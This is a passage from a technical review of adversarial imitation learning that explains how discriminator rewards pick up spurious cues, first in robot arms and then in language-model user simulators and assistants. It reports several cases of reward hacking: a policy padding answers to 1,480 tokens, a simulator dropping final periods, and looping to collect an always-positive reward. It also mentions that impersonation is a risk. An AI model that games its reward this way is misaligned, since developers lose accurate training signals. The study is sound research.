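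*Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model could recognize who was operating a remote-controlled robot. Ten people used a force-feedback controller to move a virtual ring over a series of pegs. Each practiced 10 to 15 times beforehand to reduce the effect of differences in learning. The model recognized the operator with 70% accuracy from one second of velocity, orientation and force data. On recordings from a surgical robot, its accuracy was 81%. The researchers wanted to detect intruders and did not train a reward on the data. Such signatures can also be useful, for example for estimating each operator's skill.

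### Cues the policy cannot change

The most direct evidence that spurious cues damage a discriminator-based reward comes from cues in the recording rather than the demonstrator. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images. People gave 100 demonstrations of each task by steering the simulated arm. The discriminator received images but not actions, and the reward was −ln(1 − D). The researchers argued that spurious cues become more important as a policy improves. At first, the discriminator can distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrations because the policy does the task badly. Once the policy does the task well, the discriminator can only use differences that are irrelevant to the task.

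In one experiment, a robot arm had to lift a red block with an irrelevant blue block and green block also in the scene. Standard discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks started in each of the 100 demonstrations. The policy had no control over these starting positions, so it could not earn a better reward by acting differently.

Several tests linked this cue to the policy's failure:

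- In one version, the researchers started the policy's training episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations, which made the positions useless as a cue. The ordinary discriminator then produced a much better policy, even though the final test still used new positions.
- They scored 25 new human demonstrations that the discriminator had not trained on. The ordinary discriminator gave the training demonstrations values close to 1 but put the new ones below 0.5, on the policy's side.
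- They replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every policy frame 0, as if a spurious cue separated them perfectly. On the simple lifting task, the policy earned about half as much as with their own method. With the extra blocks, it learned nothing useful. That it learned anything at all was possible because training also replayed the demonstrations themselves.

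The first test is the most convincing because it removes the cue without changing the task. In another experiment, the researchers changed the gripper from light to dark between the demonstrations and training, to imitate wear on a real robot. This change also made an ordinary discriminator's reward less useful.

Their method, TRAIL, adds a constraint to the discriminator's training. Developers collect two small sets of images, one from the demonstrations and one from the policy, that only spurious cues could tell apart. By default, these are the first ten frames of each episode, before much of the task has happened. Let G be the usual training objective, the sum of ln D over demonstrations and ln(1 − D) over policy behavior. TRAIL's discriminator maximizes

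G(ordinary samples) − 1[accuracy on the constraining sets ≥ 1/2] × G(constraining sets).

The bracket equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Whenever the discriminator classifies the early frames at least as well as chance, training pushes it to classify them worse. It must therefore stop relying on cues such as the gripper's color or the starting positions, and nobody has to list these cues in advance. Using between one and 20 early frames worked well, and performance declined gradually with more. Images of a robot moving at random in both settings worked about as well as early frames.

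TRAIL also ends a training episode early if the discriminator's score exceeds the episode's running median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful endings rare in the policy's data, so success still distinguishes demonstrations from the policy's episodes. It partly addresses the problem in the worked example, where good actions lost their reward once the policy performed them more often than they appeared in the pool.

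The next table gives the best reward in the first 12 hours of training, out of a maximum of 200. The baseline also stops episodes early, so only the constraint differs. Image distortion means random changes to the image, such as brightness, cropping and rotation. It is a standard way to reduce memorization.

| Task | Method | With image distortion | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | Baseline | about 165 | about 115 |
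| Lift a block | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
| Lift with two irrelevant blocks | Baseline | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lift with two irrelevant blocks | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

With the irrelevant blocks present, TRAIL needed both the constraint and the distortion. On four other tests without planted cues, including stacking and inserting blocks, it performed as well as the human demonstrators. Plain GAIL failed on these tests, and the baseline always did worse than TRAIL.

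TRAIL's constraint only covers cues that appear in the constraining sets. An operator's way of moving barely shows in the first ten frames and doesn't show at all in random movement, so TRAIL has no obvious way to suppress it. The experiments did not vary the demonstrator. Using early frames also assumes that they contain nothing relevant to the task. If a good demonstrator prepares the gripper in the first half-second, the discriminator learns to ignore that too.

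### Penalizing cues that work only in some settings

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) took a more general approach in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*. They assumed that task-relevant features stay equally informative across different sources of data, while spurious ones don't. They borrowed a penalty from work on image classifiers that rely on spurious features, such as the grass behind a cow.

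The penalty is the squared slope of each setting's loss with respect to w, a multiplier on the discriminator's log-odds, ln D − ln(1 − D), measured at w = 1. It is positive when changing w from 1 would lower the loss in any one setting. Suppose the discriminator relies on a tilted gripper, which is common in one operator's demonstrations and rare in another's. More extreme outputs would lower the loss on the first operator's data, so the best w there is above 1. On the second operator's data, the best w is below 1. The penalty therefore discourages relying on the tilt in both settings, while a feature that is equally reliable everywhere adds no penalty.

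The penalty could be applied to pooled human demonstrations by treating each demonstrator as a setting, but a cue that is stable across demonstrators may still be irrelevant. If everyone used the same camera, its color tint would separate all of them from the policy equally well, so the penalty would not discourage the discriminator from using it. The same goes for a mistake that every demonstrator makes. The paper also states that the method needs no explicit labels for the settings. Without them, however, a penalty on one mixed batch can only measure whether the discriminator is too confident or too cautious on average.

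Results for the penalty are mixed. In a navigation task, the researchers took demonstrations from a trained policy and varied them by adding an intermediate goal. The penalty beat no penalty in only 16 of the 32 comparisons in their table, although they describe a consistent benefit. It did better on four simulated walking and running robots, where it outscored no penalty in all 16 comparisons and a rival penalty in 15. However, scores varied widely, and one average of 2,010 had a standard deviation of 2,171. The robot tests also had no planted cue, so the gain may come from limiting the discriminator in general.

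### How an episode ends

The always-positive reward −ln(1 − D) favors long episodes. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* shows with a small example how this can make a policy avoid finishing the task. A demonstrator goes from A to B and then to the goal. A policy goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for the step from A to B, zero for the step back, which no demonstration contains, and 2/3 for the final step. These steps earn rewards of 0.69, 0 and 1.10. With rewards discounted by 1% per step, the direct route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44. The discriminator correctly identifies the step back as foreign, but the reward can't go below zero to penalize it.

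A positive reward can also make a useless discriminator look good. The same paper fixed D at 0.5 for every input in a task where a one-legged robot must hop without falling. The robot received 0.69 for every step it stayed upright. Without any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's score, which was more than behavioral cloning achieved. *TAD* reports a similar result from October 2026, in which the success rate of a robot policy rewarded with pure noise briefly reached 42% during training, compared with 26.2% for the starting policy in a separate test. A good score alone is therefore weak evidence that a reward has captured what the demonstrators did.

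*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* addresses this with the artificial end state mentioned earlier, for which the discriminator learns a reward. If demonstrators finish quickly, the discriminator can learn to recognize and reward reaching that state. The researchers tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another, using 600 demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality. The policy failed completely without the end state but learned quickly with it, despite the noise in the human data.

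The remedy assumes that the demonstrators stopped at times worth copying. In the door-opening task that Orsini and colleagues used, the task's own reward was highest when the door was fully open, but the demonstrators may have stopped slightly before that point. A reward learned from those end states would then favor stopping early.

### Action size, pauses and human data

A policy and its demonstrators may also have different speed limits. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) published *KlaskTron-IL*, a set of demonstrations and tests for a robot that plays Klask, a tabletop game in which players use magnetic pegs to push a ball into a goal. They trained a policy with GAIL in simulation, then tested its discriminator on recorded expert moments in which they changed only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator's log-odds fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had learned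 that experts stay close to the ball. But the log-odds only ranged from 0 to 0.09, equivalent to a discriminator output D between 0.50 and 0.52. The policy collapsed into passive play near the center of the board.

The researchers give a difference in speed limits as a possible reason. The trained policy that generated the synthetic expert demonstrations could command at most 0.2 meters per second. The GAIL policy could command up to 1.0, and it exceeded 0.2 on 99.65% of steps. A discriminator could therefore separate the two almost perfectly by action size, without learning anything about the game. The researchers call the result confounded because they did not rerun the experiment with equal limits.

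The explanation is less certain because the paper reports a discriminator accuracy of only 55–60%, far below what a simple rule about action size would achieve. One of the researchers' safeguards froze the discriminator whenever it recognized more than 75% of policy behavior, which may have kept it from learning that rule fully. The probe shows that a discriminator can detect a sensible feature and still give a nearly flat reward for it, but it can't show why.

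The human recordings in the same dataset contain a subtler cue. People moved the pegs on a physical board, and the researchers later calculated each action from the change in position, so the recorded action almost exactly matches the recorded movement. Friction and delay in the motors make a policy's command differ from the resulting movement. A discriminator that receives both the action and the movement could recognize human data by how closely they match. The researchers warn about this leak and removed the velocity data when they trained policies by behavioral cloning.

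*TAD* had a similar problem with actions, using demonstrations from a teacher policy. When the discriminator received both the robot's state and its actions, its accuracy approached 99.8% within a few steps, but the policy's success rate stayed at 25.4%, no better than at the start. The researchers suspect that the actions made the policy's data too easy to distinguish from the demonstrations. But weakening the discriminator until its accuracy fell to 70–80% did not help, nor did giving it only joint positions. Success reached 68.8% only after they also raised the policy's learning rate, in runs that differed in several other ways. Very high discriminator accuracy is therefore a warning sign, but removing the cue behind it may not be enough to improve the policy.

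Orsini and colleagues note that people often pause to think during demonstrations. If an operator stays still for most of the recorded steps in some position and the policy rarely does, the reward favors hesitation there, for the same reason that it favored the fumbled grasp. Synthetic demonstrations don't contain this cue because the trained policies that generate them don't need to stop and think.

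Their 2021 study is one of the few to compare human and synthetic demonstrations of the same tasks. As in their other tests, they gave the discriminator 11 trajectories and kept only every twentieth step. With human data, the discriminator needed more regularization and worked better with fewer hidden units and a lower learning rate. Like the switch to the finite penalty of −ln(1 − D), these changes limit the effect that small differences can have. This fits the idea that human data contain more irrelevant differences.

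The comparison covers only two tasks, and according to the paper, the human data came from a single operator, so the comparison can't separate the effect of mixing people from the effect of using a person at all. Some of the hammering demonstrations also scored poorly, and the researchers suspect these were failures. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about methods that have worked only with synthetic demonstrations, including the causal-invariance penalty.

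### Limiting what the discriminator can use

Most researchers don't try to identify particular cues. They limit the discriminator as a whole, in one of several ways.

A gradient penalty discourages the discriminator's output from changing too steeply as its input changes. Nearly identical images then get similar scores, which makes individual recordings harder to memorize. Spectral normalization has a similar effect by limiting how much each network layer can amplify a difference. Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of demonstrations and policy behavior. A blend that is 70% demonstration gets the label 0.7, so the output has to change gradually between the two.

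*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) introduced an information bottleneck for the discriminator. A network compresses each input into a noisy code, and the discriminator receives only the code. A penalty limits how much information about the input the code can carry, on average. With equal numbers of demonstrations and policy samples, perfect classification takes one bit per item, so any lower limit forces some mistakes. At half a bit, for example, even the best discriminator must be wrong at least 11% of the time. The codes for demonstrations and policy behavior therefore continue to overlap, and the policy keeps getting a reward that varies with what it does.

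The researchers tested the method on a simulated humanoid that imitated motion-capture recordings of human actors, with one recording per skill. The table shows the average joint-angle error in radians (lower is better).

| Limit on the discriminator | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| Noise added to inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
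| Gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

These are large gains with human data, but each policy had only one recording of one person to copy. The experiment shows that limiting the discriminator helps a policy follow a demonstration closely. It did not test whether the policy ignores the parts it shouldn't copy.

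Orsini and colleagues later found smaller differences between methods. Spectral normalization did best overall, but dropout and weight decay, two ordinary techniques from image and text classification, came close. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay keeps its parameters small. On four easy walking and running tasks, discriminators needed little or no regularization. On both tasks with human data, however, a method called PUGAIL did best. It treats the policy's behavior as unlabeled rather than all wrong, since some of it may already be as good as the demonstrations. PUGAIL may suit human data because it addresses the training labels themselves, but two tasks are too few to tell.

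All of these limits can remove useful detail because none of them refers to the task. Whether a gripper's fingers touch an object or stop a millimeter short may decide the outcome, yet the two images are almost identical, so a discriminator that must score similar images similarly has trouble rewarding the difference. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this trade-off when they fixed the strength of the bottleneck penalty instead of adjusting it during training. A strong penalty made learning faster at first, but the final policy was worse. Adjusting the penalty reduces this problem by holding the amount of information steady, but it doesn't control which information passes through the bottleneck.

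A tight bottleneck favors the features that best separate the data. If the gripper's color separates the data better than the quality of the grasp, the bottleneck may keep the color and discard the grasp quality. Żołna and colleagues argued for similar reasons that strong general regularization could worsen reliance on spurious cues. In their lifting task, the discriminator had to detect the red block's position to reward lifting it, and the same ability let it memorize the positions of the blue and green blocks. They also tried spectral normalization, the best overall method in Orsini and colleagues' later comparison. It did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed when the irrelevant blocks were present.

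## Typos, punctuation and length in language-model training

People typing in a hurry leave out periods, misspell words and keep their messages short, while chat models usually write complete, correct and fairly long sentences. A discriminator can use these features to tell the two apart as easily as it can use the color of a robot's gripper. Unlike a robot, which can't change its gripper's color, a language model can change its punctuation, so the reward can teach it to leave out periods.

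### The missing period

The most direct evidence comes from *VicSim* (Li, Liu and Huang, 2025), which simulates people reporting safety incidents so that trainee dispatchers can practice. The demonstrations were human chat logs from 2018 and 2019, taken from a reporting service that more than 200 universities and colleges use. A language model had filled in masked names and places, so the messages contain a few machine-written details.

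The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to write the reporter's next message from a summary of the incident and the conversation so far. This step trained the model further to predict the demonstrated text, which is equivalent to behavioral cloning. They then trained the resulting simulator against a discriminator built on Flan-T5, a Google language model, using ln D as the reward.

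An automatic classifier checked the messages for 36 kinds of grammar error. Only about 4% of the human messages were free of errors, compared with more than 88% of the simulator's messages without adversarial training. With adversarial training, more than 55% were still free of errors, so the training closed less than half the gap between the simulator and humans.

The most common human errors were in punctuation, usually a missing mark at the end of the message. Without adversarial training, the simulator never left out this final mark, so the discriminator learned to treat its absence as a sign of a person. The discriminator identified the source correctly 77.15% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 87.79% when the human message had a punctuation error but only 25.43% when it had no errors, compared with 50% for random guessing. The discriminator therefore mostly mistook error-free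 human writing for the simulator's. The simulator began to leave out final punctuation.

Rarer errors, such as spelling mistakes, did not spread to the simulator in this way. This is puzzling at first because an ideal discriminator would reward any error the policy makes less often than the demonstrators do. A hypothetical example shows what may have happened.

| Error | Human messages with it | Simulator messages with it | ln D with the error | ln D without it | Best accuracy from this cue alone |
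|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing final period | 40% | 0.5% | −0.01 | −0.98 | 69.8% |
| Wrong preposition | 1% | 0.1% | −0.10 | −0.70 | 50.5% |

With an ideal discriminator, leaving out the period raises the reward by 0.97 and using the wrong preposition raises it by 0.60. But a discriminator can classify about 70% of messages correctly by checking for the period, and does barely better than guessing by checking the preposition, so a network trained on a limited sample will learn the period long before the preposition. The simulator also writes the wrong preposition only once in a thousand messages, so it seldom receives the higher reward for it.

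The measured accuracies fit this explanation. They were 21.70% when the human message had a preposition error and 11.84% when its tone was inappropriate. However, the paper's discussion contradicts these figures by describing the discriminator as detecting preposition and spelling errors with high accuracy.

The experiment also can't show that a discriminator would have come to rely on punctuation without help. Li, Liu and Huang had tuned theirs to recognize grammar errors before adversarial training began, and they used prompts that encouraged the simulator to make errors. The prompts may have produced the first missing periods for the discriminator to reward. The paper does not separate the effects of these two steps from the effect of the adversarial reward.

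The tuning may also explain why the discriminator failed to detect a difference in length. The human messages averaged 9.84 words, while the simulator's averaged 15 to 17, depending on the prompt. Later studies found that such differences are among the easiest to detect.

### When errors are worth copying

When a model simulates a person, a missing period is an accurate detail. The developers want text that a real user could have written, so the discriminator's label, which records only whether a person or a model wrote the text, fits their goal well. Human raters found GPT-4's messages significantly more machine-like than real ones, but found no significant difference between real messages and those from the *VicSim* simulator. Raters who did tell people from models often relied on small points of grammar and punctuation.

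Realistic simulators may also help train other systems. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) compared two customer-service agents, one trained only on conversations with a standard, cooperative simulator and one trained partly with more humanlike simulated users. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second agent completed 36.4% of its tasks, versus 29.5% for the first, and took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, versus 18.6%. With so few chats, the difference in completed tasks could be due to chance.

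The same reward is a defect when training an assistant. Suppose a model already spells almost perfectly, and developers train it on answers from human experts who know their subject but type carelessly. The developers want the model to learn the experts' knowledge, but the discriminator may recognize the experts' answers much more easily by their spelling than by their knowledge.

Misspellings also complicate the earlier distinction between random and systematic errors. Each misspelling is rare, which would protect a policy if the discriminator judged every wrong word separately. But a discriminator that has learned to recognize misspelled words in general can treat them all as one common feature. If 20% of the experts' answers contain a misspelling and 0.1% of the model's do, an answer with a misspelling has a density ratio of 200 and a log-ratio reward of 5.3. The model can earn that reward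 with any misspelling, including one that no expert made.

### Simulated users and message length

In four 2026 studies that trained or adjusted simulated users to resemble real ones, length was either a strong cue or something the researchers had to control.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reduced each of its reference dialogues with real people to 19 measurements of the user's messages, such as words per turn, politeness and how often the user rejects what the agent says. A discriminator then learned to separate these measurements from those of a simulator that followed a benchmark's default instructions. It was 98.8% accurate on unseen shopping dialogues. The three most informative features were the share of very short messages, words per turn and variation in message length, which together accounted for about two thirds of the total importance. People wrote 9.2 words per turn on average,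 and the default simulator wrote 54.6.

This discriminator guided a search rather than providing a reward for reinforcement learning. In the search, a language model repeatedly rewrote a program that gives simulated users their instructions, such as to answer only one question at a time. The researchers worried that the search would find unnatural behavior that the frozen discriminator misjudged, so they added a second score, which falls when the simulated users are far from all real users or leave some kinds of real users unrepresented.

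After the search, simulated shoppers averaged 11.4 words per turn, and human annotators judged them to be people about as often as they did real users (80.4% and 80.0%). The results were less convincing on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The discriminator gave the simulated users an average score of 0.990, close to the real users' 0.989. But the simulated users resembled real ones slightly less than the default simulator did in how they disclosed information and asked for clarification. A frozen discriminator can therefore give a nearly perfect score to behavior that is still wrong in ways that barely affect the score.

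In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) used real WildChat conversations as demonstrations. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the users' messages, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying a given task and for sounding natural. A conversation earned the naturalness reward if a discriminator gave it more than a 50% probability of being real.

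When the researchers trained the discriminator once and froze it, the simulator earned the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, much as the small model in Chi and colleagues' experiment became long-winded. The researchers then retrained the discriminator every 25 steps, with half its data from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in the run. The table shows how often different versions of the simulator passed as human on at least one of three detectors, followed by the average scores from two of those detectors. One was trained on that simulator's conversations, and the other, Pangram, is a general detector of AI-written text.

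| Simulator | Convinced at least one detector | Score from its own detector | Score from Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 68.2% | 25.3 | 50.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without a naturalness reward | 42.0% | 6.6 | 34.4 |
| With a frozen discriminator | 11.3% | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| With a retrained discriminator | 71.8% | 9.4 | 59.2 |
| Real users | 100% | 96.4 | 85.1 |

Using the frozen discriminator was worse than using no naturalness reward. Retraining it fixed this, but the gain over simple fine-tuning was small, and the simulator became easier for a detector trained on its own conversations to recognize. The final simulator also remained wordy, using a median of 59 words for each piece of information conveyed, compared with 54 for the fine-tuned model and 34 for real users. The main benefit was that the simulator conveyed its task much better than the fine-tuned model while sounding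 about as natural.

The researchers also removed a spurious cue by giving the discriminator only the task and the user's side of each conversation. When they included the assistant's replies, the discriminator could separate real from simulated conversations perfectly, because the assistant in the simulations wrote in a different style from the ones in the real logs. The simulator had no control over that style.

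A third approach replaces the trained discriminator with a large language model as judge. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives a user's earlier messages and two replies, one from the real user and one from the simulator. It gives a score s from 1 to 7, where 7 means that the simulator's reply seems much more likely to be the real one. The reward is

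(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

The demonstrations were human messages from chatbot conversations and Reddit. The simulator received no extra reward for judge scores above 5. The researchers added this limit because in early runs the simulator learned to produce replies that the judge scored as more human than the real ones. They also penalized replies whose length differed too much from the real reply's.

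In a test, 360 people preferred the simulator's chat reply to the real user's 57% of the time (±5 percentage points). A perfect imitation would get 50%, as the simulator did on Reddit, so the higher chat figure may mean that it learned what readers expect a person to sound like. The judge compares each reply with one user's history, so this reward is designed to favor traits that distinguish an individual, and the researchers warn that such a model could be used for impersonation.

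Gul and colleagues had much less success with language-model judges. A detector classified two versions of their simulator trained with such judges as human in 14.0% and 24.5% of conversations. The studies measured success differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues relied on human participants and another language-model judge, while Gul and colleagues used a trained detector, which can pick up statistical traces that people and language-model judges miss.

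A reward can also control length without a discriminator. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator on real customer-service conversations by comparing each simulated conversation with a matching real one. The reward falls as the two differ more in number of turns and in how the customer's interest develops. This makes length an explicit target, so the policy gains nothing by exceeding it. The method requires a real conversation for each comparison and a decision about which differences to count.

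### A length shortcut in a reward with eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) gives the clearest account of how length enters a reward. Despite the title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiments. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once under instructions for adult users and once under stricter instructions for children. The researchers used these 4,000 answers to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba.

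Their method, PARED, gives the discriminator eight numbers instead of the text:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from another language model;
- the shares of five topics, which a standard algorithm finds from the words in the answers;
- the answer's length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

The discriminator is a logistic regression, so its log-odds are a weighted sum. The 44 terms in the sum are the eight numbers, their squares and all products of two different numbers. Each audience has its own discriminator, and the reward is ln D. Anyone can read off the weights, which is impossible with a large network.

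The discriminator's simplicity also limits what it can detect. The researchers show that always answering "50%" is optimal for it exactly when the 44 terms have the same averages in the demonstrations and in the policy's answers. The policy could therefore keep the discriminator at 50% without matching the full distribution of lengths or topics, let alone the text.

In the main comparison, the policy had already been fine-tuned on the demonstrations. When the researchers froze the discriminator, it had positive weights on both length and squared length. Ignoring its interactions with other features, an increase from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplied the odds it gave that GPT-5.1 wrote the answer by about eleven for adults and eight for children (log-odds increases of about 2.4 and 2.1).

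The next table shows that the policy made exactly this change. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen demonstration gets a higher score than a randomly chosen policy answer. An AUC of 1 means the discriminator ranks every demonstration above every policy answer, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the discriminator more often ranks policy answers above demonstrations. The length gap is the average difference in length after pairing policy answers with demonstrations in order from shortest to longest.

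| Measure | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length at the start of training | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean length at the end | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| AUC at the last measurement | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Length gap, adults | about 950 tokens | about 170 tokens |
| Length gap, children | about 990 tokens | about 130 tokens |
| Preferred to the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

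An AUC of 0.076 means that the reward scored a policy answer above a GPT-5.1 answer about 92% of the time. It rated the policy's answers as much better examples of GPT-5.1's writing than GPT-5.1's own answers. Yet GPT-5.1's answers averaged only 532 tokens. The policy's answers were already slightly longer than that when training began, and training on the reward made them even longer.

Refitting the discriminator corrects this because, once its training data include the policy's own long answers, extra length is no longer evidence that GPT-5.1 wrote an answer. In PARED, each refit gave half the weight to the original data and half to recent policy answers with matching demonstrations.

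The last row of the table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred each policy's answers to the original model's, excluding ties. The fine-tuned model on its own won 79.0% of the time, so training against the frozen discriminator undid much of the benefit of fine-tuning. Language-model judges often favor longer answers, but this one did not reward answers that averaged 1,480 tokens.

The frozen discriminator did not fail as badly when training started from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one. Output lengths stayed close to those of the demonstrations with either method, and the policy trained against the refitted discriminator won only 53.4% of direct comparisons with the policy trained against the frozen one, which is too close to 50% to establish a difference.

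Refitting did not produce a full match either. After fine-tuning, the policy's distribution over the eight features was close to that of the demonstrations, but further training with refitting moved it away, mainly in length. The AUC stayed near 0.5 throughout. An AUC near 0.5 may therefore mean only that this discriminator cannot detect the remaining differences.

### What a feature map removes

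PARED's eight numbers and the 19 measurements in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* are both feature maps. With a feature map, the density ratio compares how often a combination of features occurs in the demonstrations with how often it occurs in the policy's answers, so two answers with the same features get the same reward even if their wording is very different.

Restricting the discriminator's input features can remove a surface cue completely. If none of the features depends on final punctuation, leaving out a period can't raise the reward. Developers could get a similar effect by running both the demonstrations and the policy's answers through a spell-checker before the discriminator receives them. This would also remove some systematic errors, such as writing "it's" for the possessive "its", but not widespread factual mistakes.

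Wiliński and colleagues tested removing length. With the other seven features, the frozen discriminator did almost as well as the refitted one, with win rates of 83.7% and 84.6% when training started from the fine-tuned model. Leaving out length prevented the damage without any refitting. However, the reward can then no longer teach the policy to be as brief or as thorough as its demonstrators.

Cues that remain in the map can still dominate the discriminator's score. When the researchers gave a frozen discriminator only length and the five topics, its scores on new answers correlated with length at more than 0.9. The same article notes that in VARL, a related method, discriminators that read whole stories also exploited length.

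Features that look relevant to quality can also show which model wrote an answer. In a separate test, the eight features distinguished GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, with an AUC of 0.875. The AUC fell to 0.676 when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one without them. So part of the discriminator's success probably came from differences between the two models.

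The researchers also used the score to pick the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B. The chosen answer beat a random alternative in only 58.2% of comparisons, although the same score separated the two models well. They suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much. Features that separate two models may also be less useful for ranking answers from one of them.

A feature map also doesn't help when demonstrators are worse than the policy, because the policy would learn to match their lower helpfulness scores. PARED avoided this problem because its demonstrator, GPT-5.1, is much stronger than the models being trained.

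An alternative is to maximize the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly, with no discriminator. Starting from the fine-tuned Qwen model, this method won 73.8% of comparisons with the original model, while PARED won 85.8%. With Google's Gemma 3, it won 75.9% and PARED won 61.8%. Learning from demonstrations how to combine the scores was therefore not consistently better than averaging them.

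A feature map may leave out the features that matter. A correct derivation and a flawed one can have the same length and topics, and the same ratings if the model that scores helpfulness doesn't detect the flaw. A feature map suits tasks for which developers can name the qualities they want, but they have less need for demonstrations in those tasks.

### Fine-tuned answers as positive examples

Changing the examples instead of the features can also remove surface cues. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) treats learning from demonstrations as matching the distribution of whole answers. Matching is simpler for text than for robots because each new state is just the text so far plus the chosen token.

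In the experiments, however, the discriminator was trained on model answers rather than on the demonstrations themselves. As Wiliński and colleagues explain, Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned a model on the demonstrations. They gave the label 1 to the fine-tuned model's answers and the label 0 to answers from the same model before fine-tuning. They then froze the discriminator and used it to choose among several answers from the fine-tuned model.

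Having one model write both sets of answers is meant to stop the discriminator from relying on who wrote the text. Any habit that fine-tuning leaves unchanged appears equally in both sets and has a density ratio of one, so the discriminator can use only what fine-tuning changed.

But fine-tuning also teaches a model to copy errors. In the earlier example, 20% of the experts' answers contain a misspelling. If fine-tuning raises the model's own rate from 0.1% to 18%, the density ratio for an answer with a misspelling falls only from 200 to 180, and the log-ratio reward from 5.3 to 5.2. If misspellings decide the ranking, choosing the best of 16 answers would raise the rate further, to 96%, because that is how often at least one of the 16 contains a misspelling.

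Fine-tuning preserves a demonstrator's surface style to varying degrees. More than 88% of the *VicSim* simulator's messages were free of errors, apparently even after it had been fine-tuned on the human messages. For that model, using examples from the fine-tuned version would have removed most of the punctuation cue. In Gul and colleagues' study, by contrast, the fine-tuned model passed as human to a detector in 68.2% of conversations, and its messages were much closer to human length than those of ordinary chat models. PARED's discriminator could barely distinguish the fine-tuned model from GPT-5.1 at the start of training, with an AUC of 0.52.

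Fine-tuning can also introduce faults. Gul and colleagues checked for conversations in which the simulator repeated itself word for word, copied out its task or started answering as the assistant. About 24% of the fine-tuned model's conversations failed this check, compared with 12% of the real ones. A discriminator trained on fine-tuned examples would reward any of these faults that fine-tuning had made more common.

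The method therefore keeps whatever is easy for a model to copy, which may have little to do with what makes the demonstrations valuable. A small model fine-tuned on experts' solutions to mathematics problems might pick up their abbreviations and missing periods within a few hundred examples but still get the derivations wrong. The discriminator would then learn from the model's answers to reward the abbreviations, and the positive examples would lack the correct reasoning that the developers wanted.

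## Weighting demonstrations by estimated quality

Developers with mixed demonstrations can keep all of them but give the better ones more influence on the discriminator. If a demonstrated pair of situation and action counts w times, the training objective for that pair becomes

w · p_demo · ln d + p_policy · ln(1 − d),

and the ideal discriminator becomes

D* = w · p_demo / (w · p_demo + p_policy).

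Weighting each demonstration by w therefore multiplies the density ratio by w. If the weights average one over all the demonstrations, w · p_demo is itself a distribution, and the policy learns to match it instead of the unweighted pool. Giving a demonstration a weight of zero has the same effect as deleting it.

Let c be the probability that a given pair came from a good demonstrator, and let α be the average of c over the pool, which is the good demonstrators' share of the data. By Bayes' rule, weighting each pair by c/α makes the pool's distribution match that of the good demonstrators' data.

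In the worked example, the 60% of demonstrators without the habit H supply 97% of the good actions, none of the H actions and 60% of each random error. The table shows the weights that result from these shares, and how they would change if the people judging the demonstrations shared the habit and rated H as highly as the good action.

| Action | Pool | Correct weight | Resulting target | Weight from judges with the habit | Resulting target |
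|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.59 | 1.61 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| H | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| Each of five others | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Correct weights remove the habit but keep the random errors, because good demonstrators make those too, so the reward would still favor those errors once the policy was competent. Weights from judges who share the habit remove the random errors but make the habit slightly more common.

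### Confidence labels for some of the data

*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) assumes that someone has estimated c for a small part of the data, and calls these estimates confidence scores. Wu and colleagues argue that judging is easier than demonstrating, since a basketball fan can recognize a bad play without being able to make a good one. They suggest that developers could ask several people whether a demonstration is optimal and use the share who say yes, or have one person score it from 0 to 1.

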